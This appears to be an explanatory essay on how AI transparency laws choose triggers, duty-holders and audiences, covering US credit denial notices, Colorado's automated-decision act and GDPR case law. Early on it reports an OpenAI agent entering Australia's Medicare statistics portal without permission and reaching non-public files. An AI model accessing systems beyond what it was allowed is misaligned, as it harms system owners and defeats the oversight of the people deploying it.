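# Should AI transparency duties depend on who is affected or on what the system can do?

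## What a transparency duty is made of

A transparency duty is a legal duty to give information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system or something it did. The European Union and several American states have such duties in force. Some require a bank to tell customers why it refused them. Others require an AI company to publish a document about its new model or report an accident to a government office. Most laws on automated decisions base the duty on how a decision affects a particular person, while recent laws on the most powerful AI models base it on the amount of computing used to train the model or the size of the company behind it.

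Two cases show the difference. A bank's scoring system rates a loan applicant a poor risk, and the bank turns the applicant down. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and reached both public and non-public files.

The bank has a specific person to explain its decision to: the applicant, who will want to know what counted against the application and may want to contest it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists the chance to challenge an erroneous decision as one of the main benefits of disclosure. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, entitles the applicant to at least "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance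 and expected consequences of the processing. Scholars still disagree about whether this amounts to a full right to an explanation, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts, but the applicant is the person entitled to ask on either reading.

The Australian case has no applicant. The agent made no decisions about anyone, and according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached personal Medicare or patient records. This leaves open whether anybody owes an account of the incident, and to whom. The obvious recipient is the agency that runs the server, but a case could also be made for a regulator, the Australians whose medical claims make up the statistics, or the operators of other servers that a similar agent might access.

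### The four parts

Any transparency duty breaks down into four parts:

- The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into being, such as a refused loan or the release of a model trained above a set amount of computing.
- The duty-holder is whoever must give the information. In AI law this is usually the developer, which builds the model or system (EU law calls it the provider), or the deployer, which uses the system in its own activity.
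- The audience is whoever must receive the information: the person decided about, a regulator, another organisation or the public.
- The content is what the audience must receive.

A small change to one part of a duty, such as its trigger, can greatly affect how many people can use it. The GDPR's rule covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have a significant effect on the person. The Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108, a data protection treaty, has a looser trigger. It lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whenever somebody applies the results to them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) compares the two and notes that many scholars doubt the GDPR version, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside it. Both texts have the same audience, so only the trigger explains why more people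 could use the treaty's right.

Lawmakers tend to say little about what a disclosure must contain. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), who worked on a real recruitment tool in a municipality, propose in *Transparency as Answerability* to treat transparency as a relation between a system and a role. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter wonders how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor wants to know whether it treated all candidates alike. One document could hardly answer all of them. The paper also takes up the legal scholar Kaminski's point that a person's other rights largely determine what the information has to contain. Somebody with a right to correct mistakes needs to see the mistakes, and somebody with a right against discrimination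 needs to see which factors counted. The same reasoning applies to the agency with the breached server, which has to repair and investigate, so it needs to know which files the agent opened and how it got in.

### Trigger and audience are separate choices

A transparency rule about affected people need not require disclosure to those people, and a rule about powerful models need not require disclosure to a regulator. *Update Opacity* (2026), which deals with when developers should disclose changes to an AI system, makes this distinction for its own proposal. A threshold can settle when a change calls for disclosure, but it leaves open what to disclose and to whom. For example, an auditor cannot work from a generic banner, but a frontline user does not need the technical annexes.

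EU law on chemical sites separates what triggers a transparency duty from who receives the information. Under *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, a site becomes an "upper-tier establishment" once it holds dangerous substances at or above the quantities listed in an annex, regardless of who lives nearby. The directive's *Article 14 Information to the public* nevertheless obliges member states to ensure that everyone likely to be affected by a major accident receives clear information on safety measures and how to behave, without having to request it, at least every five years. Schools, hospitals and neighbouring sites receive it too. The operator must give the responsible authority much more detail, including the identity and quantity of the substances and a safety report on possible accident scenarios. If an accident could cross a border, the other state must also receive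 information.

A legislator could write an AI rule the same way, with a model's capability as the trigger and the people or organisations a failure would hurt among the audience. Conversely, a refused loan could trigger a duty for the bank to file a record with a supervisor but no duty to tell the customer anything, which would be odd but coherent.

The audience can also be a platform's operator rather than a human being. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that AI agents should have to identify themselves, and whoever authorised them, to the platforms they access. Where a user could have visited a site anonymously, the agent would by default show only that someone had authorised it, not who. The agent's access to the platform triggers the duty.

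A transparency duty is harder to fulfil when it extends to all affected parties. An affected party is any person or organisation whose interests, systems or property an AI system's action touches, which is a much broader category than an affected person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the transparency obligation for agents as covering all such parties, beyond the direct user, and acknowledges that finding and notifying them all is a hard engineering and governance problem when a company's agent has broad access to tools. A bank knows the address of every applicant it refuses, but the deployer of an agent that worked across forty websites overnight may not even have a list of the parties it affected.

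### Explanation, notice, publication, report

People use the word transparency for at least four kinds of information, and arguments about AI law often slide from one to another.

An explanation of a decision comes after the decision is made and concerns a single case. For example, under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when the deployer has based a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

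Advance notice usually tells people only that AI is involved. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* text requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026; Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but left most of Article 50 on schedule. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), an AI agent capable of interacting with people must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The duty does not cover systems that work only in the background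 or communicate only with other machines, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Published information is available to anyone and describes a system in general. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. The report lists details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

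An incident report is a notice to an authority or an affected party that a system caused harm or nearly did. The same California law requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

None of these can replace another. The refused applicant would learn nothing useful from a report on a model's release date and supported languages. A regulator who read even a perfect explanation to that applicant would not know what the lender's system does to everyone else.

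### Agents, capability and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human oversight. Tools are software the system can use to act, for instance by fetching a web page, running code or changing a database. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. A model might produce a line of code that deletes old files. The agent then decides to run the code and runs it, deleting the files. Explaining what happened requires a record of the whole chain, from the data the agent started with to the effect of its action, and Darapaneni and colleagues want systems to keep one. The argument of Brännström and colleagues matters in practice here, because no duty to explain will produce a true answer if the information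 does not exist anywhere in the system.

Much of what agents do involves no personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A table of average medical costs by region normally contains none. A non-personal action is an act by an AI system that is not a decision about an identified person and that may use no personal data. Editing a program is an example, and opening the Medicare files was another, on the facts that both sides accept.

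Capability is what a system can do, and developers mostly measure it by scores on standard tests. Because tests can be disputed and lawmakers want a number, statutes often use training compute as a substitute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can choose it separately from capability.

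Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations answers questions in a chat window but cannot send an email or open a file. Suppose also that a company connects a far weaker model to its purchasing and customer databases, gives it permission to change them, and lets it run overnight without anyone approving the changes. A mistake by the chat model causes harm only if somebody believes the answer and acts on it, while a mistake by the purchasing agent can send a supplier the wrong payment before anyone reviews it.

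The two properties are not wholly independent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating caps the permission, so a system that can only give advice never gets authority to act alone. Below the cap, a highly capable system may run under tight approval, and a less capable one may have more freedom within a narrow scope. Feng and colleagues would refine the purchasing example by distinguishing autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised all day and still be able to do very little. For a law, the tools an agent can use matter as much as whether anyone checks it.

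That leaves three candidate triggers. An affected-person rule starts from a decision with a significant effect on an identified person. A capability rule starts from what a model can do, or from a stand-in such as training compute or the developer's revenue. An autonomy rule starts from how far a system acts without human approval, and on what. They sort the same systems quite differently:

| System | Affected-person rule | Capability rule | Autonomy rule |
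|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system behind a refused loan | Applies | Does not apply to a small, specialised model | Applies if no employee approves the refusal |
| Strong model that only answers questions | Applies only if someone uses its answers to decide about a person | Applies | Does not apply |
| Weaker agent with write access to company databases | Applies only where it makes a decision about a person | Does not apply | Applies |

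The choice also tends to settle who must explain. A duty based on decisions about people falls on the deployer, such as the bank in the loan case, and one based on training compute falls on the developer. With autonomy the answer is less clear. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision by the agent's developer, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' scheme the organisation that deploys the agent authorises it and accepts the accountability. A statute would have to assign the duty to one of them or divide it between them.

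When software mostly scored and sorted people, an affected-person rule covered much of what could go wrong, and the gaps in the table mattered little. Agents now carry out long tasks with nobody approving each step, and many of those steps are non-personal actions. An affected-person rule does not cover these actions, and a capability rule covers some of them, provided the agent runs on a large enough model. An autonomy rule targets them directly, but autonomy is harder to measure than the triggers for the other two rules. A refusal is easy to recognise and a developer can count operations, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, so a legislator who used one might in effect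 write a capability rule.

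## Denial notices in United States law: credit, then Colorado's wider statute

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids them to discriminate against applicants. Congress's stated purpose was to make credit equally available to all creditworthy customers regardless of sex or marital status, and later amendments added race, religion, age and other grounds. Having to state reasons makes it harder for a lender to conceal a forbidden one, and an applicant who knows the reasons can correct a mistake or apply again in a better position. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, writes and interprets the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

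### What the lender must send

Regulation B calls a refusal an "adverse action", and the creditor must send the applicant an adverse action notice, although a third party may send it on the creditor's behalf. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, the creditor has 30 days to do this after it has all the information it normally considers. It can either state its reasons in the notice or, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains, tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

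The reasons a creditor gives for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes two answers that Regulation B expressly rules out: that the refusal was based on the creditor's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Both are true of almost every refusal, so neither helps the applicant.

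Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out a principal one. If a scorecard penalised the age of the applicant's car, the notice must list that factor, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. No fixed number of reasons is required, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

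The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice when the lender relied on information from outside its own files and the application, most often a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report and the right to dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Lenders usually put both notices in one letter, but providing one does not satisfy the requirement for the other. If a lender refuses an applicant because of unpaid debts, it must say that the debts were the reason, and saying that it consulted a credit report is not enough.

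### One refused application

Suppose Ms Ortega asks a fictional company, Northfield Finance, for a $10,000 personal loan. Northfield uses a scorecard with five factors and a pass mark of 205 points. She gets 150. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. Northfield can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The numbers here are invented:

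| Factor | Ms Ortega | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 25 | 55 | 50 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 42 | 48 |
| Past late payments | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| Income | 40 | 36 | 56 |
| Total | 150 | 208 | 236 |

Measured against the people who just passed, her largest shortfalls are card balances (30 points), length of employment (22) and late payments (15). Her income is above their average, so it isn't a reason at all. Measured against all applicants, length of employment comes first (28), then card balances (25), late payments (20) and income (16). Northfield could send either list and comply. Using the first method, its letter might read:

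> Dear Ms Ortega,
>
> We have decided not to approve your application of 20 February for a personal loan of $10,000. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - balances on your credit cards relative to their limits
> - length of employment
> - late payments on past or current accounts
>
> We based this decision partly on a report from Example Credit Bureau (address, toll-free number). The bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your report if you ask the bureau within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.
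>
> The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (if the applicant is old enough to make a contract), because any of their income comes from public assistance, or because they have in good faith used their rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The agency that enforces this law for our company is the Federal Trade Commission, Equal Credit Opportunity, Washington, DC 20580.
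>
> Northfield Finance (address)

Ms Ortega now knows which debts to pay down and which report to check. She doesn't know her score, the pass mark or how far she fell short. She also can't tell whether software or a loan officer turned her down, because a refusal triggers the same federal notice in both cases.

### The applicant can be a company

The regulation, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines an applicant as "any person who requests or who has received an extension of credit". Persfull and Dickinson (2008), answering bankers' questions about business loans, quote the definition of "person", which includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, cooperatives and governments.

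So if Northfield refuses a loan to a bakery with twelve employees, it has to notify the bakery. The rules for companies are somewhat looser. A business with revenues above $1 million is entitled only to notice within a reasonable time, which can be oral, and has to request written reasons if it wants them. But the principle is the same, and it doesn't depend on personal data. Northfield would still owe the bakery an explanation if it based the refusal entirely on the bakery's turnover, its lease and the price of flour.

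ECOA's notice doesn't fit well with a common defence of affected-person rules, which holds that the duty to explain comes from human dignity or from control over one's own data. The bakery has a right to reasons because it applied for credit and the lender refused. The law can therefore owe an explanation to an organisation, which matters for incidents such as the Medicare one, where the obvious recipient is a government agency. But a right that begins with a request excludes everyone who didn't make one. The bakery's twelve employees may lose their jobs over the refusal, and Northfield owes them no explanation. Such a right would also exclude the agency with the breached server, which never applied to OpenAI for anything.

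### Models too complex to explain

The principal reasons for a denial are easy to pick out from a five-factor scorecard, but much harder with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables. The CFPB issued two circulars on this problem. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample forms. If a model turned somebody down because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. The CFPB regarded overly broad or vague reasons as a violation in themselves, particularly where lenders used data that isn't normally in a credit file (circular reposted by Compliance Alliance).

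On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It said it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens.

The duty survived because a circular is an agency's reading of existing law. The statute still requires reasons, and citing "internal standards" is still not enough under the regulation. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* lists a version in force since 21 July 2026 that keeps its section on notifications. A lender whose model can't yield accurate principal reasons is therefore in the same legal position as before, at least on paper, but it no longer has a clear warning of how the regulator would treat it. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, but they would have to suspect that the reasons in their letter were wrong, which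 is hard to do from the letter alone.

There is some evidence that the reasons given in denial notices are sometimes wrong, or at least that lenders haven't checked them. In January 2025, CFPB examiners reported that some credit card lenders with complex scoring models had not done enough to make sure their notices complied, and directed the lenders to test how they selected reasons. The finding concerns procedures at a handful of firms, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

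The evidence that notices help applicants is also indirect. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 consumers checked their credit reports. Roughly one in five got a correction from a credit bureau after disputing something, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to put them in a worse risk category. The FCRA notice directs refused applicants to these reports, so some of them could benefit a lot. But the study didn't follow people who had received a notice, so it can't show how many would check their reports. I would guess that notices have practical value, but mostly in a minority of cases.

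### Colorado's first statute and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado tried to cover most of the areas besides credit where a refusal can change somebody's life. Senate Bill 24-205 was, according to Byte Back (2026), the first comprehensive state AI law in the country. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In practice, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, this involved a risk management policy, annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. These duties applied to the system as a whole, so a lender would have had to assess its scoring model every year even if nobody had complained about a refusal.

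The statute never took effect. The legislature postponed it, and the governor had a working group draft a replacement. Supporters told a Senate committee that the drafting had taken six months and hundreds of hours, Reed Smith (2026) reports. The sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, both chambers had passed it by 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law repeals the system-level duties and replaces them mostly with notices, which apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

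The AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 statute, and on 27 April the federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the new act drops the discrimination duties at the centre of the case. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, nevertheless described the litigation as continuing in October. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the 2024 statute two months after its repeal, although it had never applied to anyone.

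### Which decisions the new act covers

The trigger in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has several layers, and a system has to satisfy all of them:

- It processes personal data and generates output, such as a score or a recommendation, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
- The decision is "consequential", meaning that it concerns a consumer's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or sets terms that could effectively shut the person out.
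- The output "materially influences" the decision. It must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome.

Colorado's act is narrower than ECOA in that it covers only decisions about individual consumers. If Northfield refuses the bakery credit, the bakery gets a federal notice but no Colorado notice. The act also exempts some organisations regulated under other regimes, including many insurers and health-care providers.

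Northfield would have to give people in Colorado two notices. Before using the system, it must disclose that use, and a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role, instructions for finding out more (including the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data), and an explanation of the consumer's rights. Those include the right to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have the decision reviewed by a person with authority to change it.

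The attorney general has to work out the details in rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), goes well beyond Regulation B in places. A landlord who charges a tenant a double deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, say 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. An employer that rejects someone because of inferences about their socioeconomic status would have to identify the inferences and what it drew them from. A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would violate the rules. That is very close to the position the CFPB abandoned in 2025, but the proposed state rule would also cover jobs and housing.

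Borrowers may get less out of this than tenants. Under the act, a lender that sends the federal notice need not send another if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. Under the draft's fairly generous interpretation, Northfield could add the instructions and the explanation of rights to Ms Ortega's letter without having to disclose her score or explain its inferences there. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, thanked the department for spelling out when a federal notice suffices.

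### How much influence is enough

Most arguments about the rules concern "materially influence", because a deployer owes no notice if its system did not materially influence the decision. For example, if Northfield shows Ms Ortega's score to a loan officer, who also reads her bank statements and then refuses the loan, it is unclear whether the score materially influenced the refusal.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put two tests out for comment. Both presume that the output influenced the decision if it pertains to the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome is consistent with it. All three conditions are met here, so Northfield would have to rebut the presumption. Under the first test, it could show that the score had only a negligible effect, for instance because the officer recorded a decision before seeing it. The second test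 is easier for Northfield, which would point to evidence that the officer independently reviewed other substantial information supporting the refusal and had the authority and competence to decide. The score could then count as trivial because the bank statements played a significantly larger role.

The department chose the second test in its interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomes the choice but still wants the presumption removed. It argues that a competent reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool, so a presumption based on agreement penalises accuracy and confuses correlation with causation.

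Agreement does prove little, but the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the lender has the file. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to show what the officer was thinking. The second test already lets a lender with decent paperwork out of most cases involving a human reviewer, which seems to me the larger weakness for applicants.

At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt a final version. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if it can be fixed.

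### California and Australia

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only when the system makes a significant decision without human involvement. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's second test covers much the same points, so the interim draft has moved the two states' rules closer together.

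Where California's rules apply, they are stronger in some ways. The business must explain beforehand how the system works, and must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. However, many loan applicants won't benefit. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that California exempts data sets that Colorado's act reaches, including financial information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

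From 10 December 2026, Australia will instead require disclosure in privacy policies. The rule covers organisations subject to the Privacy Act that use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals and that use their personal information. Their policies must disclose this use and list the kinds of decisions and information involved. The trigger resembles Colorado's, but the disclosure is addressed to anyone who reads the policy. A refused borrower would learn that the bank uses software for credit decisions, but nothing about the refusal.

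### Few published audits in New York City

New York City's experience suggests that the threshold for coverage can determine whether such a law has any effect. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

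The study couldn't establish that most of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its own tool does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters exercise enough discretion. A New York State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in the city's enforcement. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones among the same companies.

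Colorado's "materially influence" test also leaves the first judgement to the deployer. The federal credit notice mostly or entirely avoids this problem. Ms Ortega knows that she applied and didn't get the loan, so if no letter comes within 30 days, she can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about Northfield's software. I think this is the strongest argument for having an affected-person rule apply to any refusal, whatever the degree of automation.

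### An agent that rewrites the lending policy

All these rules are based on the assumption that the important decision is the one about the applicant. Suppose instead that Northfield assigns an AI agent to reduce losses and lets it edit the lending policy. After studying tables of default rates, the agent raises the minimum length of employment from one year to three. No employee approves the change. A simple program then refuses everyone below the new minimum.

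Regulation B requires no notice on the night an AI agent triples Northfield's minimum length of employment, because nobody has applied. The next day Ms Ortega, who has been in her job for two years, applies and receives a refusal that gives "length of employment" as the reason. The letter is accurate and complies with the law, but an applicant with six months in a job would have received the same wording the week before. Northfield does not have to disclose the overnight increase or that an AI agent made it. Someone who reads the new minimum on the website and never applies gets no letter.

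Existing customers could fare worse. The regulation's definition of adverse action, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), leaves out unfavourable changes that affect all or substantially all of a class of the creditor's accounts. If the agent cut one customer's credit limit because of that customer's record, Northfield would generally owe the customer a notice. If it cut the limit on every account of the same type, ECOA would require none. (Separate federal rules require advance notice of some changes to credit card terms, such as most interest rate rises, but not an explanation of how the lender came to make them.)

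Colorado's act doesn't do much better. Tables of default rates by loan type ordinarily contain no personal data, and a policy for everyone isn't output about an individual. If the agent worked from individual loan files, it would process personal data, but its output would still be a general rule. The draft presumption of influence covers output that "sets a threshold" only if the output pertains to the person the decision is about.

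The attorney general could argue that the program applying the new minimum is a covered system, and that Ms Ortega should therefore get a notice naming the automatic reason for her refusal. The Chamber wants the rules to exclude programs that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that they exercise no discretion. Even the interim draft, by Crenshaw's account, lets a deployer rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied cut-off. That makes sense when a credit committee chose the cut-off, but if an agent chose it, Northfield could end up citing the agent's own rule as evidence that automation had little influence on the refusal.

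The repealed 2024 statute would have been more likely to reveal the change. Its impact assessments would have covered a system and everything it did to applicants, so a reviewer would at least have had a reason to ask who set the minimum and how often it changed. But the assessments were annual, so the agent might have rewritten the policy many times before anyone asked.

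## The GDPR and the refused phone contract

Under American credit law, Northfield owes Ms Ortega its reasons whether software or a loan officer turned her down, and it owes the bakery reasons too. In the EU, a refused customer's right to an explanation comes from data protection law and depends on how the company reached its decision. Customers who qualify can get a fuller explanation than Ms Ortega's letter gave, but many don't qualify.

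In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. Her dispute with the company that ran the check reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In February 2025, the court ruled on what a customer in her position can demand.

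### The chain of conditions

The GDPR applies only to personal data. The turnover of a limited company is not personal data, so the bakery would get nothing from it. When an organisation does process personal data, the special rules on automated decisions depend on Article 22(1), which the CJEU (2023), in a judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, broke down into three conditions that must all hold:

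- There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to include any measure that affects the person.
- The decision rests "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

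The word "solely" excludes the most cases. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company can't escape the rules by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. But Ms Ortega would probably have no claim to an explanation from Northfield under these rules if Northfield operated in Vienna and its loan officer really weighed her bank statements against her score.

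If all the conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

The company must also tell the person in advance that it makes automated decisions, and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences for them. Article 13 imposes this duty for data the company collects from the person, and Article 14 for data it gets elsewhere. Article 15 entitles the person to the same information on request, along with a copy of their personal data. The company normally has a month to answer.

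Recital 71 goes further and lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but none of the articles just described contains the word "explanation". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that recitals can influence how courts interpret an EU law but lack the force of its operative text. Scholars spent years arguing over whether the right existed.

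### The argument of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, argued in 2017 that the GDPR did not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that an earlier draft had put explanation among the binding safeguards, but the negotiators moved it to the recital. They also argued that a notice under Articles 13 and 14 comes before the decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences. On this view, CK could learn that the credit agency scores people by age and address, but not why she failed the credit check.

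Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can use it, and that a person needs it mainly to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining a decision. For example, someone who has Northfield's points table and Ms Ortega's application can work out her score.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought the right to an explanation would do little good even if it existed. Laypeople often could not act on the explanations that researchers could extract from machine-learning models, and few people have the time or expertise to police the companies that score them. Edwards and Veale put more faith in duties that apply to the whole system, such as impact assessments and certification.

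### When a score is itself the decision

Before the CJEU reached CK's case, it had to deal with the division of roles between credit agencies and banks. The agency sells a score to the bank, and the bank refuses the loan.

In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

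The Wiesbaden court saw that the loan applicant could be left without an explanation of her credit score. If only the bank made a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank would have to, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU prevented this by treating the score itself as the decision wherever the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

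The CJEU counted a prediction as a decision because of how other people use it, which moved the duty to explain from the bank to the company that understood the model. The Court put no figure on "strongly". A lender that follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 is presumably covered, and one that follows it in 60 may not be. The argument in Colorado over "materially influence" is about much the same threshold.

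The ruling did not give OQ her explanation either. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether the score had played a determining role and whether an exception permitted the scoring.

### What CK could demand

CK's operator had relied on an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how little the company told her when she asked about it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose more, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found against it. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't let her understand how it had reached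 the score.

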